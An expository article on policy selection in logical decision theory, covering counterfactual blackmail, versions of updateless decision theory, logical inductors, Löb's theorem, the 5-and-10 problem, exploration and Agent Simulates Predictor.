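# Choosing a policy in advance: the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and the troll bridge in logical decision theory

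## Actions, policies and uncertainty about mathematics

Policy selection is a way of making decisions in which an agent chooses a rule for acting before it works out the details of its situation. It belongs to decision theory, the study of which option is best given what an agent wants and believes. Policy selection matters most in problems with a predictor, which is anything, including another player, whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's behaviour. Examples are a shopkeeper who sets prices by guessing what a customer will put up with and a program that reads another program's source code before dealing with it. Choosing a rule early gives a predictor something to forecast, but it also means the agent chooses while it knows very little.

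Abram Demski and others developed the procedure in 2017 to repair decision theories in which agents reason about mathematical facts they have not yet computed. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) described it as a compromise that does roughly the same job as an older proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), but less elegantly. Understanding where the compromise works requires expected utility, the difference between an action and a policy, a theory of probability for unproved mathematics, and one theorem of logic.

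### Actions and policies

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which attaches a number to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an option a is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome o, if the agent does a) × U(o)

When utility is measured in money, a ticket that costs 2 and pays 10 with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so buying it is better than declining, which has utility 0. The hard part is interpreting the "if" in "what happens if I buy the ticket", and rival decision theories differ mainly in how they do so.

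An action is one thing done at one moment. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent will do for each thing it might observe or compute. An agent can look at its situation and then choose the best action given what it saw, or it can choose the best policy before looking and then follow it. The two methods usually lead to the same behaviour, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, constructed a case, counterfactual blackmail, in which they lead to different behaviour.

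A wealthy agent trades on the stock market. A researcher has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond in simple situations. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least 150 million dollars. After release, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher 100 million dollars. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

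Suppose the agent finds that the virus has been released. Paying costs 100 million and refusing costs 150 million, so an agent that chooses its action at this point pays. But the researcher foresees the agent's policy before deciding whether to release the virus. If the policy is to pay, the researcher releases it and the agent loses 100 million. If the policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't release it and the agent loses nothing.

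If the virus is ever released, an agent that refuses to pay loses 50 million dollars more than it would by paying, for no benefit it can still obtain. A perfect predictor would never release the virus on such an agent, but an imperfect one might do so by mistake, with probability q. The refusing agent then expects to lose 150q million dollars, while an agent that pays every time loses 100 million, so refusing is the better policy as long as q is below two thirds.

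Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses among policies can always pick the policy of responding to each observation as an action-chooser would, so the wider choice does not make it worse off, whereas the action-chooser cannot imitate the refuser. The argument assumes that the agent can work out what each policy would bring. This is a large assumption for an agent that has to choose quickly, and it causes most of the problems with policy selection.

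### The choice as the output of a computation

The refusing agent in the blackmail case relies on a link between its choice and the researcher's earlier prediction. An agent that follows causal decision theory, the standard theory among philosophers and economists, ignores this link because it holds fixed everything its action does not physically cause, including past predictions. An agent that follows evidential decision theory can account for the link because it treats its own action as evidence and uses the conditional probability of each outcome given that action.

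"Logical decision theory" is a family of theories, including timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that others may also run or predict. When the agent considers what would happen if it refused, it supposes that the computation returns "refuse" everywhere, whether in its own hardware, in a copy of the agent or in the researcher's model of it.

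The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and therefore defects whatever p is. The other program does the same, so both get 1. But the programs are identical, so they cannot choose differently. An agent that takes this into account compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates purely out of self-interest.

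Choosing policies does not by itself supply this kind of reasoning. In a variant of the blackmail story, the researcher copies the agent's original source code before the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse. A causal reasoner believes that nothing it does now can change what the copy would do, so it leaves itself unchanged and pays when the demand arrives. An agent that regards itself and the copy as running the same computation rewrites itself, because it expects the copy to reach the same conclusion.

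Nobody has a satisfactory general account of this "supposing". A given program on a given input has only one output, so supposing that it returns another means supposing something mathematically false. Soares and Fallenstein call the missing piece a theory of logical counterfactuals, and they describe the two attempts they discuss as partial. The work on policy selection mostly uses conditional probabilities instead, which the market described below makes possible.

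### Updateless decision theory in three versions

An agent is updateless about a fact if it chooses using the expectations it had before learning the fact, so that its choice also accounts for cases in which the fact does not hold. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed the first version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.0. The agent is a program S that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. The world is another program, or one of several candidates, that may call S or something logically equivalent to S. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how those world programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. The agent never deletes candidate worlds that conflict with X, and it ignores a world only when its own output makes no difference there.

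This is already enough for the blackmail case. The researcher's prediction depends on what S returns on the input "the virus is out", and returning "refuse" is better according to the prior, the probabilities held before any observation.

UDT 1.0 can fail when the agent's responses to different observations have to fit together. Suppose two copies of one program wake in separate rooms, one red and one blue. Each must press button A or button B, and they win 100 dollars each if they press different buttons. The copy that sees red considers "my code returns A on seeing red", but the value of that output depends on what the code returns on seeing blue, which the copy is uncertain about. If it thinks A and B are equally likely there, pressing either button has an expected value of 50 dollars. The copy in the blue room faces the same tie. If both break the tie alphabetically, both press A and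 win nothing.

In UDT 1.1 the agent compares whole policies. There are four in this game, and two of them, "A on red, B on blue" and the reverse, are worth 100 dollars. Both copies go through the same list, settle on the same policy by the same tie-break, and then press the button it assigns to their room. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the formula. For each map f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

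EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. It finds the best map, f*, before using its input at all, and then returns f*(X). In many problems the two versions lead to the same action.

Neither formula accounts for how long the computation takes. An agent with limited time has to stop evaluating maps at some point, and it must decide when. In Demski's summary, UDT 2 makes two changes. Its policies are programs instead of tables from inputs to outputs, and the agent decides as it goes along how much time to spend looking for the best one. Using programs lets a policy refer to calculations that nobody has finished, as in "work out whether this number is prime, and cooperate if it is". Policy selection is close to UDT 2 but gives the agent a small, fixed amount of time to choose a policy. The agent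 can still take longer to decide what to do, because one of the available policies is to think for longer and choose then.

UDT 2 has a central difficulty, which policy selection inherits. An updateless agent is supposed to choose using the expectations it had before it learned new information. But calculation changes an agent's probabilities just as observation does, so someone has to specify which earlier state of knowledge to use when judging a policy.

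### Probabilities for unproved statements

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed or proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an observer who knows a computer's algorithm but not its output. If the output depends on a coin toss in another room, the observer cannot work it out by reasoning alone. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the observer can, so the uncertainty is logical.

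Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner already knows every theorem, but a real agent needs sensible probabilities for mathematical claims before it has proofs.

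Garrabrant and colleagues obtain probabilities for mathematical statements from a market. Each statement has a share that is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price each day is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so a price of 75 cents on day n means a probability of 75 percent. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

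Traders buy and sell at the listed prices. A trader is a strategy that takes the history of prices up to today and returns a set of orders. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a fixed floor but no ceiling, so that the trader risks a limited sum and can make unlimited profit.

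Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, from the day the theorem was published, make a profit of 50 cents on each share. A trader can exploit prices even if the individual statements are never proved or refuted. If it is provable that at least one of φ and ψ holds, a trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent 5 dollars on shares worth at least 10 dollars in total.

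A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, a condition called the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that computable logical inductors exist. Roughly, their method combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day looks for prices at which it would not trade. Such prices exist because the definition admits only traders whose orders vary continuously with the prices. Without that condition, a trader could buy the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents, since it would then be true, and sell it at any other price, since it would then be false. No price would stop the trading. If the orders are continuous, there is always a price in between at which the buying and selling cancel.

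The prices converge, and in the limit they form a consistent probability distribution. For any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can list, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 dollar as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents. In the long run, the prices of mutually exclusive statements add up to no more than 1 dollar, even if no one can yet tell which of them is true.

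The logical induction criterion implies almost nothing about prices on any particular early day. It rules out unlimited profit, but a market can lose a large finite amount to its traders and still satisfy it. One could even replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast they set in, and they call the algorithm impractical. This weakness is serious for policy selection, because the agent uses early prices to choose its policy. Demski points out that the method can work with bad early beliefs, but those beliefs have to reflect how bad they are, so that the agent picks a policy of waiting instead of committing to something rash. The criterion does not guarantee that early beliefs will reflect this.

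### Deciding from market prices

A logical inductor supplies probabilities and leaves the choosing to something else. The usual way to build an agent on top of one is to let it maximise conditional expected utility. The agent is itself a program, so "this program returns a" is a mathematical statement and has a price like any other. The same goes for statements about the utility u that results. After n steps of the market, the agent computes for each option a

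E(U | a) = Σ u × P(the utility is u and the program returns a) / P(the program returns a)

and takes the option with the highest value.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the other player might be a program that is similar but not identical to the agent. If the market prices are 45 cents for "both cooperate", 45 cents for "both defect", and 5 cents for each mixed outcome, the agent's expected utility is (0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 1.8 given that it cooperates and (0.05 × 3 + 0.45 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.2 given that it defects, so it cooperates. From the same prices, a causal reasoner would use only the overall 50 percent chance that the other player cooperates, and would calculate expected utilities of 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

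This is evidential decision theory applied to mathematical facts, and it has the same known faults. If the agent is certain not to take an option, the formula divides by zero. If it is nearly certain not to, the answer may be worthless. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged, so the action looks terrible. The market does little to correct such a belief. A bet on what happens if the agent takes option a is in effect called off when the agent takes something else, so traders can't profit from correcting a wrong price if the agent never takes that option. The standard remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking an option the agent would otherwise reject.

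Another fault is that an evidential agent can pay for good news. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a different blackmail story. The agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent, asks by letter for 100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the agent has received the letter, paying implies that there is no scandal and a loss of 100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of 150 million. So the evidential agent pays, although the payment cannot affect whether there is a scandal.

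The fault disappears if the same agent applies the same formula to policies before any letter arrives, because its choice of policy then gives no evidence about whether there is a scandal. If its policy is to pay, it loses 100 million in the 99.6 percent of cases without a scandal and 150 million in the rest, an average of 100.2 million. If its policy is to refuse, it loses 150 million in the 0.4 percent of cases with a scandal and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.6 million.

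### Provability and Löb's theorem

Some predictors in later problems look for proofs about the agent instead of estimating probabilities. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so PA has sentences about what programs return and what PA itself can prove. The notation □P means "there is a proof of P in PA".

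One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every P, since that only amounts to saying that whatever PA proves is true. It does not, and Löb's theorem shows how far it falls short:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove outright. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". The sentence "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is a way of stating that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove it, PA would also prove that 0 = 1.

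The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, built so that PA proves L is equivalent to □L → P. Suppose PA proves □P → P.

1. If L has a proof, then so does □L → P. And □L has a proof as well, because PA can check its own proofs. Together these give a proof of P. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Combined with the supposition, this means that PA proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA proves L, and therefore also □L.
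4. From □L and step 2, PA proves P.

Löb's theorem matters for decision theory because P can be a sentence about what a program does. For example, a program might search through all the proofs in PA for a proof that it will return "yes", and return "yes" if it finds one. If such a proof exists, the program returns "yes", and PA can prove this conditional from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program returns "yes". The search finds this proof, so the program returns "yes" rather than searching forever.

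## A predictor with less computing power than the agent

Policy selection came out of attempts to build an agent on top of a logical inductor. An agent that maximises conditional expected utility at the inductor's market prices can choose wrongly even between 5 dollars and 10 dollars. The usual fix fails in a new way when someone is predicting the agent's choice.

### The 5-and-10 problem

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take 5 or 10, and its utility is the amount it takes. It faces this choice on every day n, and each time it uses the market's current prices to compare the expected utility of the two options. Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that with some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the 5 every time instead of learning to take the 10.

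Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it all on conditional bets about the agent's utility. Each bet is conditional on the agent taking one option and is void if the agent takes the other. The trader uses these bets to hold the expected utility of taking the 5 at about 5, which is correct, and that of taking the 10 at about 0, which is wrong. No other trader can afford to move the prices, so the agent takes the 5. The trader breaks even on its bets about the 5, because their price was fair, and gets its stake back on its bets about the 10, because they are void. It can therefore do the same the next day with the same amount of money. The market still satisfies the logical induction criterion.

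Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment that the problem is easy to avoid in this example, because "If the agent takes the 10, its utility is 10" has a short proof. If the market had to give every proved statement a probability of 1 and respect propositional logic, no trader could hold the value of the 10 at 0. But the market is meant for decisions in which the agent can't prove what each option will bring and has to generalise from experience, and the wealthy trader is still a problem there.

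The standard fix is exploration. Garrabrant's amended agent takes the 5 whenever the price of "the agent takes the 5" is below a small threshold ε, takes the 10 whenever the price of "the agent takes the 10" is below ε, and otherwise compares expected utilities as before. Let ε be 1 cent, and suppose the price of "the agent takes the 10" drops to half a cent. The agent then takes the 10, and a share that cost half a cent pays a dollar. Traders exploit this pattern by buying these shares, which pushes the price back up towards 1 cent. In the long run, the price stays near the threshold and the agent takes the 10 about one time in a hundred, on days that no efficient trader can identify in advance.

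Each time the agent explores, the wealthy trader loses money, because it must pay 10 on a contract it sold for almost nothing. Eventually the trader runs out of money and the agent learns what the 10 is worth. From then on, the agent takes the 5 only when it explores, on about a fraction ε of days, so with ε = 0.01 it earns 9.95 a day on average.

The agent has to take the option that looks bad. A commenter, William_S, asked whether it would be enough to fund traders who bet that every option has a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat answered that it would not, because the wealthy trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the 10, no matter how likely other traders think that is.

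Agents that search for proofs instead of consulting a market explore in their own ways. One is the chicken rule, which makes the agent take any action it has proved it will not take. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) describes a less visible one. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, then assuming it does leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. The agent can therefore prove that taking the action has a wonderful outcome, which leads it to take the action.

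An agent that explores at a fixed rate ε keeps losing something forever, and this could be disastrous if it makes many decisions and some of the options are ruinous. If the rate shrinks over time, it must not shrink too fast. If the agent explores on day n with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected total number of explorations is 1, and a rich enough trader can survive that. With probability 1/n, the rate still falls to zero, but the expected total grows without limit. Even this is not enough if the trader interferes only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the probabilities on those days again add up to 1. The agent has to explore often enough on every set of days that an efficient trader could single out. No schedule helps if one of the options is so bad that taking it once destroys everything.

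### What an agent learns from unforeseen actions

An agent that explores may take an action either because the action has the highest expected utility or because the exploration clause applies. Garrabrant's main objection to exploration is that other parties may be able to foresee the action in one case but not in the other.

In Garrabrant's illustration, the agent chooses between 5 and 10 as before but also gets a reward that depends on how strongly the market expects it to take the 5. Apart from a constant that keeps the numbers small, its utility is

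U = amount taken + 100 × P(the agent takes the 5)

where P is the market price on the day of the choice. If the agent takes the 5 with probability p and the market knows p, then its average utility is 5p + 10(1 − p) + 100p, or 10 + 95p. An agent that always takes the 5 gets 105 and an agent that always takes the 10 gets 10.

The exploring agent nevertheless learns to take the 10. By the time it compares its options, the price is a fixed number that it can look up. The market can't foresee which days are exploration days, so the price is the same on those days as on any other. With ε = 0.01, the agent's experience looks like this:

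| What the agent usually does | P(the agent takes the 5) | Utility from taking the 5 | Utility from taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |
| Takes the 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |

Taking the 10 earns 5 more in both rows. An agent that starts out taking the 5 finds that it earns even more on the rare days when it takes the 10, so it switches. The market then comes to expect the 10, and the agent's utility drops from about 104 to about 11. Its data are accurate, but they only show what taking the 10 earns when the market doesn't expect it.

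Garrabrant also observes that this difficulty goes away if the predictor is much more powerful. A predictor that knows when the agent will explore would predict the 5 on exactly the days when the agent explores into the 5. Those days would earn 105, and days of exploring into the 10 would earn 10, so the agent would have the evidence it needs. Exploration therefore has to be foreseeable to the predictor but not to the agent, since the agent's conditional probabilities would otherwise be worthless, and these two requirements seem to conflict.

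A comment on *Predictable Exploration* (2017), a post that proposed a way to meet both requirements, attributes the failure to the agent breaking links between its action and other computations. An exploring agent tries to break every link with anything that predicts it, and it counts only what stays correlated with its action anyway as a consequence of that action. This also breaks links that would have been useful, such as a short piece of reasoning that a partner could use to work out what the agent will do.

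### Choosing from an early market

The simplest way to make exploration predictable is to use a random-number generator that anyone can predict. As *Predictable Exploration* points out, the agent could then predict it too, and would again have no sensible probabilities for the actions it knows it won't take. In games, an opponent who can see that the agent is about to cooperate may also take advantage of the agent, which would then learn never to cooperate.

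The post handles the problem in games by having the agent explore policies instead of actions. A policy can depend on a forecast of the other player. NicerBot, for example, cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to, so an opponent who foresees this policy has a reason to respond well to it. The post has the agent choose its policy using an earlier state of the market, so that the agent can't predict the exploration. Anyone who has run the same market for longer can predict it.

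Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turned this into a definite procedure. To make decision number n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the market for m = f(n) steps, where f grows much more slowly than n. Demski gives log n as an example.
2. For each policy p in a finite set Π(n), it uses these early prices to estimate the expected utility of following p.
3. On most occasions it selects the policy with the highest estimate. On exploration days it selects one at random from Π(n).
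4. It continues running the market to step n.
5. It applies the selected policy to the market's state at step n and takes whatever action results.

Each policy is a program that takes the late market's prices as input and returns an action. The policy "take the 10" ignores its input. Another policy is "take the action with the highest expected utility at the late prices", so the agent of the 5-and-10 problem is still one of the choices. Demski notes that most of the interesting policies do little computation of their own and leave most of it to the late market.

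The estimate in step 2 has the form

E(U(x) | f(x) = m and the agent selects p in decision x)

with the expectation taken at the early prices. The formula refers to an unspecified decision x because the early market may not yet trade statements that mention n itself. If f is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, then decision number 1,000,000 uses a market that has run for 19 steps, and the estimates cover all decisions from 524,288 to 1,048,575 together. Demski expects this vagueness to do little harm, because the policy can later take the actual n into account. To make sure that the early prices are sensible for statements of the required length, he assumes a stronger market than usual, one that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit.

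The exploration in step 3 uses a statement that refers to its own price. Let E be the statement "the early market's price for E is below 1 cent". The early market can't price any one such statement well, because E is true if its price is below 1 cent and false otherwise. Across many decisions, about one in a hundred of these statements turns out to be true. The agent explores when E is true, which is effectively random to the early market. But another player who runs the same market past step f(n) can see from the price whether E is true, and so which policy the agent has selected. This player needs only a little more computing time than the agent used to make its selection.

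The set Π(n) has to grow with n, or the best policy might never be in it. But if it grows too quickly, the agent will keep choosing badly even if the estimate for each policy eventually becomes accurate, because at any time most of the policies will be new and their estimates poor. When the agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, it will then mostly be picking the one with the largest error. For example, if a thousand policies are each really worth 10 and the errors are spread evenly between −5 and +5, the highest estimate will be close to 15.

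Demski relies on traders to correct the error. Suppose the selected policies are on average worth δ less than their estimates. A trader's orders have to vary continuously with the prices, so it can't always tell which policy the agent will select. But it can find all the policies whose estimates are within some margin, smaller than δ, of the highest estimate, and bet that each is overpriced. The bets on policies that the agent doesn't select are void, and the bet on the selected policy makes money on average. In an unexploitable market, that profit can't remain available forever. The trader needs time to go through the policies, so Π(n) must grow slowly enough for an efficient trader to keep up. Demski thinks it quite likely that some rate of growth works but does not derive one.

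With these parts, the agent solves the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, since it explores into every policy and a false belief about "take the 10" can't last. It also avoids the trap in Garrabrant's variant if the forecast comes from the late market, which has had time to compute which policy the agent selected. If the agent selected "take the 5", the price of "the agent takes the 5" is close to a dollar and the agent earns about 105. If it selected "take the 10", it earns about 10. The agent can learn about this difference by exploring over policies, which it could not do by exploring over actions.

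Paul Christiano asked in a comment whether this procedure gets anything right that UDT 2 gets wrong. Demski did not expect it to. He thought its advantage was its precise definition, which UDT 2 lacks. He also described policy selection as only mostly updateless, with f determining the degree.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box with 1,000 dollars in it and an opaque box that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to one-box. In the usual versions, the predictor is far more capable than the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out the prediction before it chooses.

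An agent that does this gets only 1,000 dollars. If it finds the opaque box full, it can get 1,000,000 dollars by one-boxing or 1,001,000 by two-boxing. If it finds the box empty, it can get nothing by one-boxing or 1,000 dollars by two-boxing. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars in either case, so the agent always two-boxes. A predictor needs little computing power to foresee this, so it leaves the box empty.

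In the version for agents that search for proofs, the predictor has much less time than the agent but stronger axioms. The agent can run the predictor's entire search, prove what is in the box, and then two-box as above. The predictor can't run the agent's much longer search, but its stronger axioms let it prove in a few lines how that search will end.

With logical inductors, computing time is the only difference between the agent and the predictor that matters, because a market that runs for long enough comes to assign high probability to the results of stronger proof systems. The agent runs its market for n steps and the predictor runs one for g(n) steps, where g(n) is smaller than n. This predictor can make mistakes, but if the agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing, its forecasts eventually become correct and stay correct.

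Policy selection works here if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). For instance, the agent might select its policy after 19 steps and act after 1,000,000, while the predictor stops after 1,000. At step 19 the market has not yet computed the prediction, so its prices can still reflect a correlation between the agent's policy and the contents of the box. By step 1,000 the predictor has had time to reproduce the selection and respond to it. By step 1,000,000 the agent can see exactly what the predictor did, but a policy of one-boxing does not depend on that information.

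Which policy is best depends on how the predictor fills the box. Demski considers two rules. Under one, the predictor puts in money in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box. If the agent one-boxes with probability r and the forecast is accurate, the opaque box contains 1,000,000r dollars. The agent always gets this amount, and it gets the other 1,000 dollars when it two-boxes, so its expected earnings are

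1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r) = 1,000 + 999,000r

This is highest at r = 1. Under the other rule, the predictor puts in the full million if its forecast is at least 95 percent and nothing otherwise. The agent then earns 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − r) if r is at least 0.95, and 1,000(1 − r) if r is lower.

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected dollars, proportional rule | Expected dollars, 95 percent cutoff |
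|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,500 | 500 |
| 0.94 | 940,060 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 950,050 | 1,000,050 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the cutoff, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 0.95, which earns about 1,000,050 dollars on average. An agent that explored predictably over actions would not discover this policy, because it would only learn what happens when it predictably one-boxes and when it predictably two-boxes. To follow the policy, the agent needs a source of randomness that the predictor can't predict. It can use its extra computing time to get this randomness from self-referring statements again, this time about prices that the market reaches only after the predictor has stopped.

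The extra 50 dollars are hardly worth the risk in practice. If the forecast comes out slightly below 95 percent, the agent loses the million, so always one-boxing is the better policy if the chance of such an error is more than 1 in 20,000. The results for policy selection describe what the agent and the predictor converge to as n grows, and they don't bound the size of the predictor's errors at any particular n.

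Demski applies the same analysis to a story in which the predictor decides whether the agent will exist. Someone who wants flowers planted writes an agent whose goals have nothing to do with flowers, but runs it only if they predict that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it selects its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it selects planting, for the same reason that it selects one-boxing. If its axioms or sensory data already imply that it exists, it gains nothing by planting, and policy selection doesn't help. How early to choose is a difficult question in general, and here no choice of f is early enough if the agent knows from the start that it exists.

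### Why a shorter proof search is not enough

In the discussion of *Predictable Exploration*, Demski explained why he doubts that an agent that reasons by proofs could use the same trick by selecting its policy after a short proof search and acting after a long one.

Suppose the predictor searches for a proof that the agent one-boxes, using Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and fills the box if it finds one. The agent has far more time but reasons in Peano arithmetic alone, which can't prove the extra axiom. The agent would do well if it stopped early. It could reason that if it one-boxes now, there is a short proof of this for the predictor to find, so the agent gets the million. The agent doesn't have to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound, because it only needs the predictor to find that proof. The agent would find no proof of a higher payoff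 in the time available, so it would one-box.

But an agent that always stops early loses the benefits of thinking longer in other problems. To stop early here and still think longer elsewhere, it has to recognise that this is a problem in which it should decide now. According to Demski, this would require a proof search short enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could still follow its reasoning if it acted immediately, but long enough for the agent to verify that the predictor won't reach a false conclusion in its limited time. Unless it verifies this, the agent can't rule out getting the money from both boxes by thinking further.

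Demski thinks it very unlikely that any length meets both conditions, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if there is a short proof that "if P has a proof of up to a certain length, then P is true", then P itself has a short proof. The agent can't quickly establish that a class of proofs is trustworthy before it has seen what they prove. It can check the predictor's conclusions by running the predictor's search, but by then it has used more time than the predictor has, so the predictor can't follow its reasoning.

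A logical inductor can come to trust a more powerful reasoner, such as the predictor, to a limited extent without a proof that it is reliable, because that reasoner has been right before. The inductor's prices for theorems likewise become accurate before it has the proofs. Demski therefore thinks, but has not proved, that there is quite likely to be a period in which the early market already trusts the predictor and the predictor can still see what the agent selects.

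### Learning to one-box from experience

Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches decision theory through learning theory, objects to posing the problem this way. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she argued that an agent has to learn everything it knows, so one can't assume a model of the world without explaining how the agent could have learned it. For Newcomb's problem, one has to ask how the agent learned that the predictor is accurate.

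If the agent meets the predictor repeatedly, it can learn from experience. Kosoy says that any reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it gets, will converge to one-boxing in the repeated problem because one-boxing earns more reward. In the model that such an agent learns, taking one box causes the money to be in it, which isn't physically true but fits everything the agent observes.

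Kosoy uses incomplete models for predictors that are too complex for the agent to model in full. These models describe some features of the world and leave the others open. The agent values each model by the payoff the agent can guarantee if the model is true, whatever happens with the open features. Kosoy applies this to a repeated version of the blackmail letter about a possible scandal. In one model, with the earlier figures, a scandal has a probability of 0.4 percent whatever the agent does, so the agent can guarantee an average loss of no more than 0.6 million dollars per round by refusing to pay. In another model, which also fits all the observations, paying prevents the scandal. But this model leaves open whether a letter will arrive, and the agent can't pay without one, so it can only guarantee a loss of no more than 150 million. The agent therefore ends up refusing, which is also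 the better policy when it chooses before any letter arrives.

Demski asked what such an agent would do against a predictor much slower than itself. He worried that it would never settle on one choice, because a model in which one-boxing brings the million looks attractive while it two-boxes, and a model in which the box is full anyway looks attractive while it one-boxes. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can model it completely and will learn that one-boxing for long enough fills the box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, he said, the agent will converge to two-boxing.

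Kosoy doubts that this second result counts against the agent. She had once joked about a "predictor" whose code is a single instruction to defect, plus a comment that it defects only because it knows the other player will. We shouldn't expect any agent to get that program to cooperate, and a sufficiently weak predictor is not much different. Demski agreed that the agent should stop caring about the prediction once the predictor is weak enough.

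They disagreed about agents with little future to learn from. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Two-boxing once then gains 1,000 dollars now and costs 1,000,000 dollars at the next meeting, so it is worthwhile only if the agent values a dollar at the next meeting at less than a tenth of a cent today. That would take extreme impatience, unless the next meeting is very far off or may never happen. Kosoy thinks an agent with such preferences should two-box, because it prefers the immediate gain.

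Demski replied that impatience can't be the whole explanation. If the predictor has the agent's source code and time to think before the first meeting, an agent that predictably one-boxes is richer after that meeting, regardless of any future rounds. If the agent knows which meeting is the last, it will two-box then, so it has no future reward to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning can undo cooperation over many earlier rounds.

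Kosoy raised two objections to a predictor that is right the first time. An agent with much more computing power could work out the forecast and do the opposite, and the agent would still have to learn that the predictor is reliable. Demski answered that the agent could make itself unpredictable but has no reason to. To let the agent learn, he proposed that it spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same type, trying only to get the best result in each one. It could notice that deciding early often gives a better result when another party is forecasting its choice, and then decide early in the real problem, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. He conceded that the agent might notice this too late, in which case it can probably do no better than two-box.

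Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched how to get a similar effect from reinforcement learning. In a design she calls Turing reinforcement learning, the agent can choose which programs to run on an attached computer. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate it. The simulation fails only if the agent runs a program that needs more computing power than the predictor has, in which case the predictor might, for example, assume that the agent will two-box. Over many rounds, the agent can learn the incomplete model that if it runs only programs the predictor can simulate and one-boxes, the box will be full. This model guarantees a million dollars per round, so the agent converges to one-boxing as long as no other strategy can exploit the predictor. The agent might also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its internal state, but that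 model doesn't predict what the state will be, so it guarantees only the 1,000 dollars and doesn't affect what the agent does.

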